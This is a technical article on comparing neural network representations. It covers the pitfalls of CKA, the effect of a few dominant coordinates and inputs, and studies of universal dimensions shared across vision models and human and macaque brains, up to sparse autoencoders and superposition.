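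Standardising also makes CKA depend on the native axes. Suppose a network has two independent units with variances 100 and 1, and a second network has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees. CKA between them is 1 before standardising. Both units in the second network have variance 50.5, so standardising only rescales its activations. In the first network, standardising makes the variances equal, which lowers CKA to 0.71 even though the original distances between inputs were the same in both networks.

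### A few very large dimensions

In language models, the choice of preprocessing can determine the result because a few residual coordinates are far larger than the rest. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between random words in text, using BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet models with 768 coordinates per layer. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, this coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77.

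A large but constant coordinate would raise every similarity by about the same amount, without changing which words look most alike. To test whether the top coordinate did more than this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and compared the similarities of 500,000 word pairs before and after. The new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, and 4.6% in BERT's eleventh. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was removed but only 23% after three were. Most of the variation in similarity between word pairs in these layers therefore came from a few coordinates.

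The dominant coordinates had much less influence on the models' predictions than on similarity scores. Timkey and van Schijndel set each one to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted words changed. Removing these coordinates barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. In BERT, the gap between their influence on similarity scores and on predictions was smaller. The coordinates mostly tracked full stops and the first position in the text.

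CKA squares the variances, so a high-variance component can affect it by more than its share of the variance. Suppose two networks each have one component with variance 100 and a thousand with variance 1. The large component has only 9% of the variance, but if the networks share it and nothing else, their CKA is 10,000/11,000 = 0.91. Variance is more concentrated in some models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in the middle layers of models like this, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance. Models whose activations grew gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds of components.

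The resulting scores can be misleading. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, before training the smaller one to imitate the larger. The middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, although the smaller model solved 24.5% of the problems in a mathematics test and the larger solved 82.9%. CKA averaged 0.98 across the middle block, so it hardly distinguished one pair of layers from another. A few very large coordinates dominated these scores. Masking them lowered another measure, the cosine similarity between the larger model's activations and a linear projection of the smaller model's, from 0.88 to 0.29.

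Yang and colleagues then trained the smaller model to match the larger one's activations in every layer. Its accuracy rose for ten steps and then collapsed, while the similarity it was trained to increase kept rising. Leaving the large coordinates out of the training objective lowered the final score from 11.3% to 5.6%, so the inflated similarity was not the cause of the collapse, or at least not the only cause.

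*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether the large activations arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. It gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models developed the same kind of outlier inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger. The paper takes this as evidence that the outliers serve a function. This is compatible with the findings of Timkey and van Schijndel, who intervened only in the last four layers. A coordinate may be needed for processing and still carry little information about how inputs differ.

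### A few dominant inputs

A small group of inputs can distort a score in the same way. A heatmap of CKA between every pair of layers in a very deep or wide image network often shows a large block of layers that look nearly identical. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* traced these blocks to the first principal component. If one component dominates both layers, the CKA formula reduces to c₁₁, the squared correlation between the two layers' first components.

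In layers that belonged to a block, most images scored low on this component, but a few scored orders of magnitude above the median. If 1% of the images have scores 50 times the typical size, they account for about 96% of the component's variance. In one ResNet-164, the high-scoring images all had blue backgrounds, while in another with a different seed they had white backgrounds. This explains why layers within one network looked alike while the same layers in two networks did not.

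Removing the 10% most dominant images from the comparison eliminated the block in all three networks tested this way, and removing 1% was enough in one of them. The images had a real effect on the network, since plain blue or white pictures produced even larger activations than the photographs the colour came from. But the similarity between layers reflected their responses to a small fraction of the images. Randomly altering colours during training reduced the blocks, and a penalty on the first component removed them without reducing accuracy on new images.

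### Changing CKA without changing function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how much CKA can change when part of the data moves. They compared a set of activations X with a copy in which some of the points had moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the difference between moved and unmoved points becomes the copy's dominant component. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original activations separate the same two groups. Its limit is

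(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖²/E‖x‖²) · √D,

where ρ is the fraction of points in one of the groups, m is that group's mean in X, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points. D is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², a measure of how many components share the variance. It is 11 for eleven equal components and 3.6 for the one large and ten small components in the earlier example.

Moving a single point far enough brings CKA between the original and altered activations close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and a point that originally had average length, CKA approaches about 0.001 as that point moves away, although the other 9,999 stay in place. The distance required is very large, and in activations from a network trained on CIFAR-10, one point had to move by thousands of units. Moving a whole class of images lowered CKA at much shorter distances. Davari and colleagues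 chose the direction of movement so that the same linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both versions, yet CKA fell to almost zero.

They then retrained a whole network to produce a chosen CKA heatmap while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made the layers look as different as possible. They also produced heatmaps shaped like a carrot and a goblin while keeping accuracy above 85%. PCA of a network whose layers they had made look alike showed that the retraining had moved a set of points from one class far away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest.

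These networks did have different geometries, so their CKA scores were not wrong. But the experiments show that neither a high nor a low CKA score is enough to tell whether two networks work in similar ways. Davari and colleagues do not conclude that CKA should be abandoned, since ordinary training may rarely produce such changes. They are more concerned about downloaded models whose training is unknown, and recommend using several scores, including Procrustes.

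Ordinary training can also produce networks that differ in geometry but not in function. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three simple tasks, such as remembering three binary values. The networks learned the tasks, except that one type failed to learn to generate sine waves, so the researchers left it out of that comparison. Even so, SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and by nonlinearity, and CKA gave similar results. In some comparisons, a trained network was more similar to an untrained network of the same type than to a trained network of another type. The networks' dynamics were much more alike. In the memory task, for example, the networks typically had eight stable states, one for each combination of the three values, with similar paths between them.

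*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning and reports that they can differ considerably from the results of model stitching, a functional measure. Model stitching feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works.

### When each kind of preprocessing is justified

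Centring is appropriate in nearly every comparison between networks, because a constant added to all activations does not distinguish one input from another. Centring does not, however, reduce the influence of coordinates with a large variance. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by checking whether the similarities between words agreed better with people's judgements. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still dominated the similarities.

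Standardising improved results most consistently, in all but the early layers of BERT. It makes sense when the scales of individual units are arbitrary, or when a few coordinates obscure the information of interest. It is harder to justify for testing whether two networks have the same geometry, because it changes the distances and makes the result depend on the native axes. It also amplifies noise by giving a unit that hardly responds to anything the same variance as an active one.

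Whitening before computing CKA gives mean squared CCA, up to a constant that depends on the widths. Whitening is therefore justified when differences in scale between directions do not matter, such as when comparing what a flexible linear readout could recover. It requires many more inputs than units. If the smallest components are mostly noise, an analyst can drop them before whitening, but the cut-off affects the score, as it does in SVCCA.

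Removing the top components is the most drastic option. In the example, removing the largest component from both networks lowers CKA from 0.91 to 0 if they shared only that component, and raises it from 0.09 to 1 if they shared only the other ten. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the top seven components generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one worked better. Removal is easiest to defend when the leading components reflect a known nuisance, such as punctuation or a background colour, and the analyst decides how many to remove before seeing the scores.

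Removing components by rank can also remove different content from each network, since the largest component of one may correspond to the third largest of the other. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) avoids this problem when it compares a language model's activations on clean and altered text, by removing the five coordinates with the highest variance on the clean text from both matrices. Two different models have no such common coordinates, but an analyst can instead remove the nuisance itself from both, for example by leaving out the first position and punctuation marks, and report the score with and without them.

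## Scoring single components across vision networks

A score for a whole layer can be high because two networks share one large component or because they share many small ones. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner individually scored more than 200,000 components from image networks to find out which ones recur. Most were specific to one network. A small subset recurred across the networks and also matched activity in the human visual cortex.

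The choice of basis affects how universal each component is, but not the total amount that two networks share. Rotating the axes can turn one universal component and one idiosyncratic component into two of intermediate universality.

### The universality score

A layer of an image network usually has many channels, each of which measures one feature at every position in the image. Chen and Bonner used photographs of everyday scenes to score each component of a target network in five steps.

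1. Keep only each channel's largest response to each photograph, wherever in the image it occurs. This is called global max pooling.
2. Run PCA on one layer's pooled responses to 72,128 photographs, and keep every component with nonzero variance.
3. Compute the component's scores for 872 other photographs.
4. Predict these scores from the pooled channels of a second network, using all its sampled layers at once. The method is ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Fit the weights on four fifths of the photographs, predict the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has served as the test set.
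5. Average the correlations between predicted and actual scores over the five test sets. Repeat with every other network in the set as the predictor, and take the median.

If r_{d,m} is the correlation for component d when network m is the predictor, the universality score is

U_d = median(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, …, r_{d,M}).

A score near 1 means that most of the other networks carry the same signal in some linear combination of their channels, but they need not have a matching component or unit. Chen and Bonner applied PCA only to the target network. PCA was unnecessary for the predictor because rotating its channels does not change the predictions of a ridge regression.

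The median can hide features that a minority of networks share. In a set of nine networks, each component is predicted from the other eight. If three of those networks recover a component with a correlation of 0.9 and five with a correlation of 0, the component scores 0, the same as one that no other network has.

The first step, max pooling, also makes the scores depend on the native axes, even though PCA comes afterwards. Suppose a layer has two channels and responds to an image with (1, 0) at one position and (0, 1) at another. Max pooling gives (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0) after a 45-degree rotation. Applying the same rotation before pooling gives (0.71, 0.71). Two networks that differ only by a rotation of their channels could therefore have different pooled components. Pooling also removes all information about position, so the study compares which features networks detect and provides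 little evidence about how they represent layout.

### Most components are specific to one network

Chen and Bonner assembled four main sets of networks. The first contained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained from different random seeds. The second had 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet photographs, including vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. The third had nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. The fourth had 20 untrained ResNet-18 networks.

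In every trained set, universality scores clustered near 0, and a much smaller group of components scored near the top of the scale. Highly universal components appeared at all depths, so they included more than the simple edge and colour detectors that image networks tend to develop in their first layers. Four other networks, trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places, also had a subset of strongly shared components.

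The totals count each layer separately, so a signal that passes unchanged through nine layers of a network can contribute nine components. The study therefore shows how common universal components are within layers, but it does not count the distinct signals in a whole network.

To compare the components with the brain, Chen and Bonner used fMRI recordings from eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs. They predicted each component from each person's responses in about 15,000 voxels of the visual cortex, then averaged the resulting correlations over the eight people to get the component's "brain similarity". Components with high universality tended to have high brain similarity.

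| Set | Networks | Components | Rank correlation of universality with brain similarity | After controlling for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architectures | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Tasks | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Components with more variance might be easier to predict from anything, whether another network or a brain, so the last column shows the correlations after controlling for a component's position in the eigenvalue spectrum. This control roughly halved the correlations in the trained sets but did not remove them. Few components had high brain similarity but low universality, which suggests that the match between these networks and the brain depends little on any particular architecture or task.

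The untrained networks complicate this argument because they have the highest correlations in the table. Photographs have regularities, such as gradual changes in brightness, that survive random filters and also affect the brain. A correlation between universality and brain similarity is therefore not evidence of learning. Chen and Bonner rely instead on the shape of the relationship. In untrained networks, brain similarity rose slowly and roughly linearly with universality. In trained networks, it rose steeply at the top of the universality scale, so their most universal components matched the brain much better than those of untrained networks.

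### Meaning and matching

Chen and Bonner also tested whether the shared components of deep layers represent more than brightness and texture. They took the 100 most universal components from the penultimate layers of the networks trained on different tasks. On a two-dimensional map of these components, photographs of people, sports, animals and food formed separate groups. They also used RSA to compare the components with a language model's representations of captions people wrote for 73,000 photographs. The correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal components and 0.05 for the 100 most universal components of the untrained networks.

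In the 2024 preprint, Chen and Bonner ran this test on the two-dimensional maps and found 0.35, 0.00 and 0.03. The published version uses the components themselves, which is a better test because flattening 100 dimensions into two distorts distances. The results of the two versions agree closely, so the mapping method is unlikely to have produced them. The least universal components could still encode something useful, since caption similarity measures only the kind of content that people mention in a sentence.

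To check whether regression was creating similarity by combining many channels, Chen and Bonner replaced it with the single channel that correlated most strongly with the component on the training photographs. All the scores fell, but components that scored high with regression still tended to score high.

This check is stricter than regression, but it compares a principal component of one network with a single channel of another. A component spread evenly over many independent channels would correlate only weakly with each of them, even in an exact copy of the network. Matching the components of one network to those of another, regardless of rank, would test more directly whether the same principal axes recur.

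Some of the ten highest-variance components in a layer scored as low on universality as components ranked between about 100 and 1,000. Chen and Bonner add that some modern architectures and training objectives seem to produce large, highly idiosyncratic components. A study that keeps only the leading components, assuming they are the shared ones, could therefore miss the shared content of such networks.

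Universality also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner give the example of networks trained to count the red pixels in an image. The count would be universal within that set but of little use to other networks and brains. All the networks they studied were conventional image models trained on natural images, so it remains open whether the same components would recur in networks trained on drawings, for example.

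### How a universal component can disappear

Suppose a layer has two components, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. A second network can predict 90% of the variance of x₁ and 10% of the variance of x₂, and the two predictions are uncorrelated. On Chen and Bonner's scale, which uses correlations, the components score √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so the first looks universal and the second mostly idiosyncratic.

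Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

With ordinary linear regression, the best prediction of a sum is the sum of the best predictions. The predictable part of z₁ therefore has variance

(0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5,

and the same holds for z₂. Both new axes still have variance 1, so each has half its variance predicted and a score of 0.71. The universal dimension has disappeared, although neither network has changed. At a general angle θ, the predictable shares are

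0.9 cos²θ + 0.1 sin²θ and 0.1 cos²θ + 0.9 sin²θ.

They add up to 1 at every angle.

PCA could return either pair of axes here because the variances are equal, but the problem can also occur when they differ. In the earlier example of two independent features encoded 60 degrees apart, the variances differ, so PCA determines the axes, but its components measure the sum and the difference of the features. If a second network has only the first feature, its activations predict half the variance of each component. Both components then score 0.71, which doesn't show that the networks share the first feature completely and the second not at all.

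An intermediate score can therefore come from either a signal that the other network represents imperfectly or a mixture of a shared signal and a private one. Many of Chen and Bonner's components had intermediate scores. An analyst could separate the two cases by using CCA to look for the most predictable directions within the layer. In the example, CCA would return the original axes, with squared correlations of 0.9 and 0.1.

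High scores are easier to interpret than low ones, because rotation can hide a shared direction but can't create one. The share of variance that can be predicted along any direction is a weighted average of CCA's squared correlations, so if 90% of a component's variance is predicted, at least one CCA direction must be at least that predictable.

The total also limits how many directions can be shared. Suppose a layer has 500 components, of which 20 have 90% of their variance predicted and 480 have 1%. The shares add up to 18 + 4.8 = 22.8. Any other set of 500 uncorrelated axes for the layer would have the same total, so at most 25 of them could reach 90%. If nearly all the components in a layer really have scores near 0, most of the axes in any uncorrelated set for that layer can't be universal.

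This guarantee is exact for ordinary regression from one network. It holds only approximately for Chen and Bonner's scores, which take the median over several networks and use a separate ridge penalty for each component. It also requires uncorrelated axes, because correlated dimensions can carry parts of the same signal and so exceed the limit. This could be true of the non-negative dimensions that Hebart (2026) used to compare 162 networks in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. Chen and Bonner suggest that non-orthogonal or sparse dimensions might show more universality.

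### Are the shared dimensions few or many?

Chen and Bonner claim that each network needs fewer than ten dimensions to match the brain about as well as it does with all of them. They first chose the layer of each network that best matched the brain under RSA. They rebuilt that layer's activations from only its ten, or five, most universal components and repeated the comparison on 436 photographs that they had not used to choose the layer. The similarity to the brain hardly fell, and it rose slightly in the trained sets.

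Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, argues that representational similarity analysis (RSA) mostly registers directions with high variance. It barely detects the many more dimensions in the middle and tail of the spectrum, each of which has little variance. On this view, networks can share a small core while each also has many dimensions of its own.

For example, suppose a layer has 500 components and the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k. The first ten components carry 43% of the variance. Linear CKA and RSA weight components by squared variance, which raises the share of the first ten to 94%. A copy of the layer with only these ten components would have a CKA of 0.97 with the original. The score would change little whether the other 490 matched the brain perfectly or not at all.

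*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, by Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, reports the same insensitivity in brain recordings. The paper used RSA to compare two people who saw the same images, and the correlation stayed nearly the same when one person's data was reduced to the first ten principal components. A different method showed that the two brains shared many more than ten dimensions. A stable RSA correlation after such a reduction is therefore weak evidence that networks and brains share only about ten.

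Chen and Bonner selected components by universality, not by variance. The experiment suggests that the most universal components don't all come from the low-variance tail, because keeping only those would probably have changed the RSA score considerably. Two useful comparisons would be to keep the ten largest components regardless of universality, and to keep ten large but idiosyncratic ones. If the ten largest did as well as the ten most universal, variance alone could explain the result.

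Mineault's objection is much weaker against the universality scores, because a correlation does not depend on the variance of the component being predicted. The 400th component therefore counts as much as the first. By this measure, most components were specific to one network, as Mineault proposes, so his account is compatible with Chen and Bonner's findings. His objection does undermine the inference from RSA that the remaining dimensions do not matter.

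Variance can still affect the regression scores through the predictor network. Each ResNet-18 in the seed set contributed about 1,830 components on average, so it must have had at least that many pooled channels. The regression had to estimate a weight for every channel from about 698 photographs, four fifths of the 872. Suppose a predictor has 1,830 independent, normally distributed channels of equal variance, and a target component exactly copies one direction in their space. With no ridge penalty, the expected correlation on new photographs is about

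√(698/1,830) = 0.62,

although the component is fully shared. If the copied direction has a tenth of the variance of the others, the correlation is only about 0.08, even with the best ridge penalty.

Real channels are strongly correlated, so their large shared directions are much easier to recover, which is consistent with scores near 1. But a score near 0 can mean either that the other network lacks the signal or that it carries the signal too weakly to detect with 698 photographs. Chen and Bonner's finding that most components are idiosyncratic is therefore less secure than their finding that some are universal.

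Researchers could settle this by showing the networks more photographs, since only the comparison with the brain is limited to the 872 images that all eight people saw. If the low scores rose steadily with the number of training photographs, many of the components that seem unique to one network would be shared after all. If the scores levelled off near 0, the networks would differ in their low-variance components.

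### Shared dimensions between people

Gauthaman and colleagues looked for weak shared dimensions directly, using fMRI recordings from the same eight people. They used a method they call cross-decomposition because ordinary PCA doesn't separate variance in responses to the images from variance due to noise.

Let X and Y be the centred responses of two people to the same n training images. The method factors the table of covariances between their voxels,

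XᵀY/n = U S Vᵀ.

Each column of U is a direction in the first person's voxel space, and the matching column of V is a direction in the second person's. The pairs are ordered by shared covariance. The researchers then projected both people's responses to new images onto these directions and calculated the covariance for each pair. If two people share nothing along a pair of directions, the expected covariance on new images is 0, whereas an ordinary principal component has positive variance even when it is pure noise.

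The range of nearly four orders of magnitude comes from comparing two viewings of the same images by one person. Between people, the range was slightly more than two orders of magnitude, or somewhat over 100 dimensions. This comparison could use only the 766 images that every participant had seen at least twice, and the small number of images may explain the smaller range. In the dimensions the researchers could test, people shared most of the image-related variance, although individual differences gradually increased further down the spectrum.

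The shared covariance fell roughly as k^(−1.5), so the hundredth dimension had about a thousandth of the covariance of the first. To detect such weak signals, Gauthaman and colleagues averaged over groups of neighbouring ranks, with about three groups for each tenfold increase in rank. The evidence for sharing in the tail therefore applies to groups of dimensions, not to any particular dimension.

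This averaging helps explain why the two studies give such different impressions. A correlation across 872 photographs has a standard error of about 0.03, so a component whose true correlation with another network is 0.03 will look much like one that is not shared. Averaging 100 such components with independent errors would reduce the standard error to about 0.003 and make the weak sharing easy to detect. Chen and Bonner's cluster near 0 could contain many of these weakly shared components.

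The two studies also used different axes. Cross-decomposition finds a new pair of bases for every two people, while Chen and Bonner used the principal components of the target network. When Gauthaman and colleagues aligned brains by anatomy alone, without rotating the voxel spaces, they detected only about ten shared dimensions, compared with about a hundred when they allowed rotation. The distinction between shared axes and shared geometry therefore applies to brains too, and a restrictive choice of basis can hide most of the shared dimensions.

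Extensive sharing between people's brains does not imply that neural networks share as much with one another, because people belong to the same species, while the networks in two of Chen and Bonner's trained sets differed in architecture or task. The brain study does show that a small set of easily detected dimensions can be part of a much larger shared set, so failing to detect the rest is not evidence that they aren't shared.

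Principal components that explain little of the variance in brain activity can also capture structure that people notice. In *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) ran PCA on one person's responses in the ventral visual stream, the part of the visual system most involved in recognising objects. For each of 40 components, they made one group of photographs with extreme scores and another chosen at random. Participants in an online experiment judged which group's images were more similar to each other. They did better than chance for 18 of the 40 components, and these were spread across the first 100 ranks.

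Component 6 was one of the 18, and its extreme images showed human and animal faces. Component 90 also passed the test, although its extreme images came from a mixture of categories with no obvious theme. These results are further evidence against dismissing components because they are small or hard to label. They do not show that people use these components in everyday vision, or that the same components exist in other brains.

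*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons between networks and brains. It identifies the dimensions of a person's brain responses that can be predicted reproducibly in repeated recordings, then measures how well another person's brain, or a vision network, recovers each one. In some cases, a trained network and a randomly initialised one predicted the brain about equally well overall but recovered different dimensions, a difference that a single accuracy score would have hidden.

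### Predicting networks from brains

Studies of vision networks have traditionally measured how well a network predicts neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also measured how well neurons predict a network's units. They recorded from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images shown to the monkeys included 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and 300 drawings and other variations.

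Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons often had units that the neurons could not predict. Muzellec and Kar found that predicting one monkey's neurons from another's worked about equally well in both directions. They concluded that the networks contain dimensions that are not accessible in the brain. The units that the neurons predicted well, which they call common units, were more closely related to behaviour than the others.

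The study also supports the conclusion that networks have a shared core and many private dimensions. It agrees with Chen and Bonner, whose components with low universality had low brain similarity, even though one study scored principal components and the other scored units. Mineault suggests that the private dimensions may be brittle features that do not help networks generalise. He notes in support that networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a network, were easier to predict from the brain.

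But the asymmetry does not have to mean that networks have more kinds of information. Reverse predictivity averages over a network's units, and each unit mixes many components. If the units have equal variance, the average share of variance explained equals

Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the variance of component i and sᵢ is the share of it that the brain predicts. Suppose the brain predicts the first ten of 500 components perfectly and the rest not at all. If the variance of component k is proportional to 1/√k, reverse predictivity is 12%. If the spectrum is steeper, with variance proportional to 1/k, it rises to 43%. The number of shared components is ten in both cases.

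One experiment partly supports this explanation. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks without labels and added a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance fell from one component to the next in one layer. They compared this layer with recordings from 168 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex. In the networks where the variance fell fastest, the recordings explained 29% of the variance in the layer's units, up from 12% in the network trained without the penalty, but the networks became somewhat worse at predicting the recordings.

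The penalty also changed what the networks learned, so reweighting the same dimensions may not explain the whole increase. Kostousov and colleagues found that the variance became concentrated in fewer effective dimensions, as the calculation requires, but they also suggest that training reorganised the dimensions that networks and brains share. Scoring each component separately before and after applying the penalty would distinguish these possibilities. If only the weighting had changed, brain responses would predict the same components as before, and those components would account for more of the variance in each unit.

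The number of recording sites also limits the comparison, because a linear prediction from 168 sites can vary along at most 168 directions, however many dimensions the whole brain region uses. A unit that these sites fail to predict may depend on information in unrecorded neurons, or on information that the region carries only nonlinearly. The monkey-to-monkey comparison shows that recording from neurons does not by itself produce an asymmetry, but it can't show how many of a network's unpredictable dimensions would remain unpredictable with recordings from the entire region.

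## The same question asked with neurons, non-negative factors and sparse dictionaries

Chen and Bonner's universality scores apply to principal components, which must be orthogonal. Researchers have also compared networks using dimensions that cannot take negative values, sparse dictionaries of overlapping directions, and the networks' own neurons. Each choice of axes depends on different assumptions, so a match between two networks means something different for each.

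### Dimensions without negative values

Florian Mahner, Johannes Roth, Hebart and colleagues compared 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of objects, with 12 photographs for each of 1,854 categories. The models' penultimate layers have different widths and no common axes, so the researchers described each layer by a table S of similarities between photographs. The similarity of photographs i and j is

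exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where zᵢ is the activation vector for photograph i and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then searched for a table W with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries, such that WWᵀ comes as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength of that dimension in each photograph.

If negative entries were allowed, the dimensions would be arbitrary. For any rotation Q,

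(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

so W and WQ fit the similarities equally well. Now suppose that for every dimension there is a photograph that has only that dimension. Its row in W has a single positive entry, and rotation turns this row into a multiple of one row of Q. If WQ has no negative entries, then Q has none either. Two non-negative rows can be orthogonal only if they are never positive in the same column, so each row of Q has just one nonzero entry. Q can therefore only reorder the dimensions.

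This result depends on the photographs. If W had two columns and every row pointed somewhere between (2, 1) and (1, 2), rotating the axes by up to 26.6 degrees in either direction would leave all the entries non-negative. Non-negativity would then rule out some choices of axes but still allow many others.

To compare two models, Hebart and colleagues paired the models' dimensions one to one so that the total squared cosine similarity between paired columns was as high as possible. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for chance because non-negative columns overlap even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated dimensions that each cover a random half of the photographs have a squared cosine of 0.25, while two that each cover a random tenth have one of 0.01. The researchers estimated the chance level by shuffling the photographs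 in one of the two tables.

The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed at a median of only 0.84, which sets a practical ceiling, and the highest score was 64% of it. In 80% of models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. The ranking of models by universality stayed similar when the researchers switched to photographs of cluttered scenes (a correlation of 0.81) or used a random fifth of the models (0.97).

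One-to-one matching can make a shared concept look less universal than it is. Suppose one model has a dimension for animals, while another splits the same photographs equally between a dimension for mammals and one for birds. The animal dimension has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each of them, but the matching can pair it with only one and must pair the other with an unrelated dimension.

### What the universal dimensions contain

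Online participants viewed the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. In the most universal group, 80% of dimensions had a shared object or concept, with or without a shared appearance. Purely visual dimensions were about equally common at all levels of universality.

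Instability could explain part of this pattern, because a dimension that changes from run to run is hard to label and to match. Comparing each dimension's universality with its stability within its own model would show how large this effect is.

Universal dimensions did not contribute more to a model's similarities than other dimensions. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less of the similarity table the remaining dimensions explained. The correlation between this drop and universality was 0.01 across all dimensions. Keeping only the dimensions that contribute most would therefore not isolate the universal ones.

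Universality did not depend on a model's size or its ImageNet accuracy either, and differences between architectures were not statistically significant. Training on a narrow task seemed to matter more. Groups of ResNet-50 networks trained on single tasks had average universality scores between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. Among these groups, those trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest.

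Models with more universal dimensions also predicted recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex better, with a correlation of 0.74. In another test, people picked the odd one out of three photographs. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of their choices and the other half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

The method still relies on several assumptions. The researchers set the number of dimensions to 50, although they report that other numbers gave similar results. They also chose σ separately for each model, partly to make the factorisation stable. A single principal component can run from dark to bright images, but non-negative factors need a separate dimension for each end. Because the similarities depend on distances, directions with little variance hardly affect them, so the study provides little evidence about the small components that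 Chen and Bonner scored. Hebart and colleagues add that their factors cannot recover features that a network stores in superposition.

### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is possible if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active for any one input.

For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its projection onto each of the other two directions is cos 120° = −0.5, which a rectified linear unit in the next layer turns into zero. The next layer can therefore read all three features without error, provided only one is active at a time.

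PCA cannot find these features, because a two-dimensional space has at most two principal components. If the features are independent and equally variable, the covariance matrix is also proportional to

u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + u₃u₃ᵀ = 1.5 I,

so every direction has the same variance. Yet the features are easy to see in a plot, because the points lie along three rays from the origin.

Sparse autoencoders are trained to find such rays. An encoder turns each activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds the results to reconstruct the original vector. The learned directions form the dictionary and do not have to be orthogonal. Training for sparsity discourages rotating them, because describing a point on one ray with rotated directions would usually take several nonzero numbers instead of one.

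Even a linear comparison, the most lenient of the three standards for a shared representation, can miss shared features when they are in superposition. Suppose a second two-unit network has the same three features, but the first two point in opposite directions and the third is at right angles to both. Its next layer can also read each feature when that feature is active alone. But linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn this arrangement into the first network's, where the same two features are 120 degrees apart.

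Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much different arrangements of features across units lower the scores for matching units. A unit that carries a single feature correlates at 1/√n with a unit in another network that mixes n independent features equally, or 0.58 for three features. The score also falls when both networks mix two features per unit but pair them differently, so that a unit for features 1 and 2 correlates at only 0.5 with a unit for features 2 and 3. Longon and colleagues also proved that the matching score rises to 1 if the features are sparse enough, the mixing satisfies certain conditions, and a method recovers the features exactly.

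To test this, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct 64 artificial features, each active 10% of the time. The networks had 8, 16 or 32 hidden units, and the two in each pair differed only in their random seed. The paired networks arranged their shared features differently, and almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network with a matching score of 0.5 or more. The researchers then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network and matched dictionary features instead of units.

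The soft-matching score rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units, and it approached 1 with 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features. It fell with 8 units, and the researchers suspect that those two networks had learned largely different features. The researchers used sparse autoencoders with random weights as a baseline for any gain that came only from longer and sparser lists.

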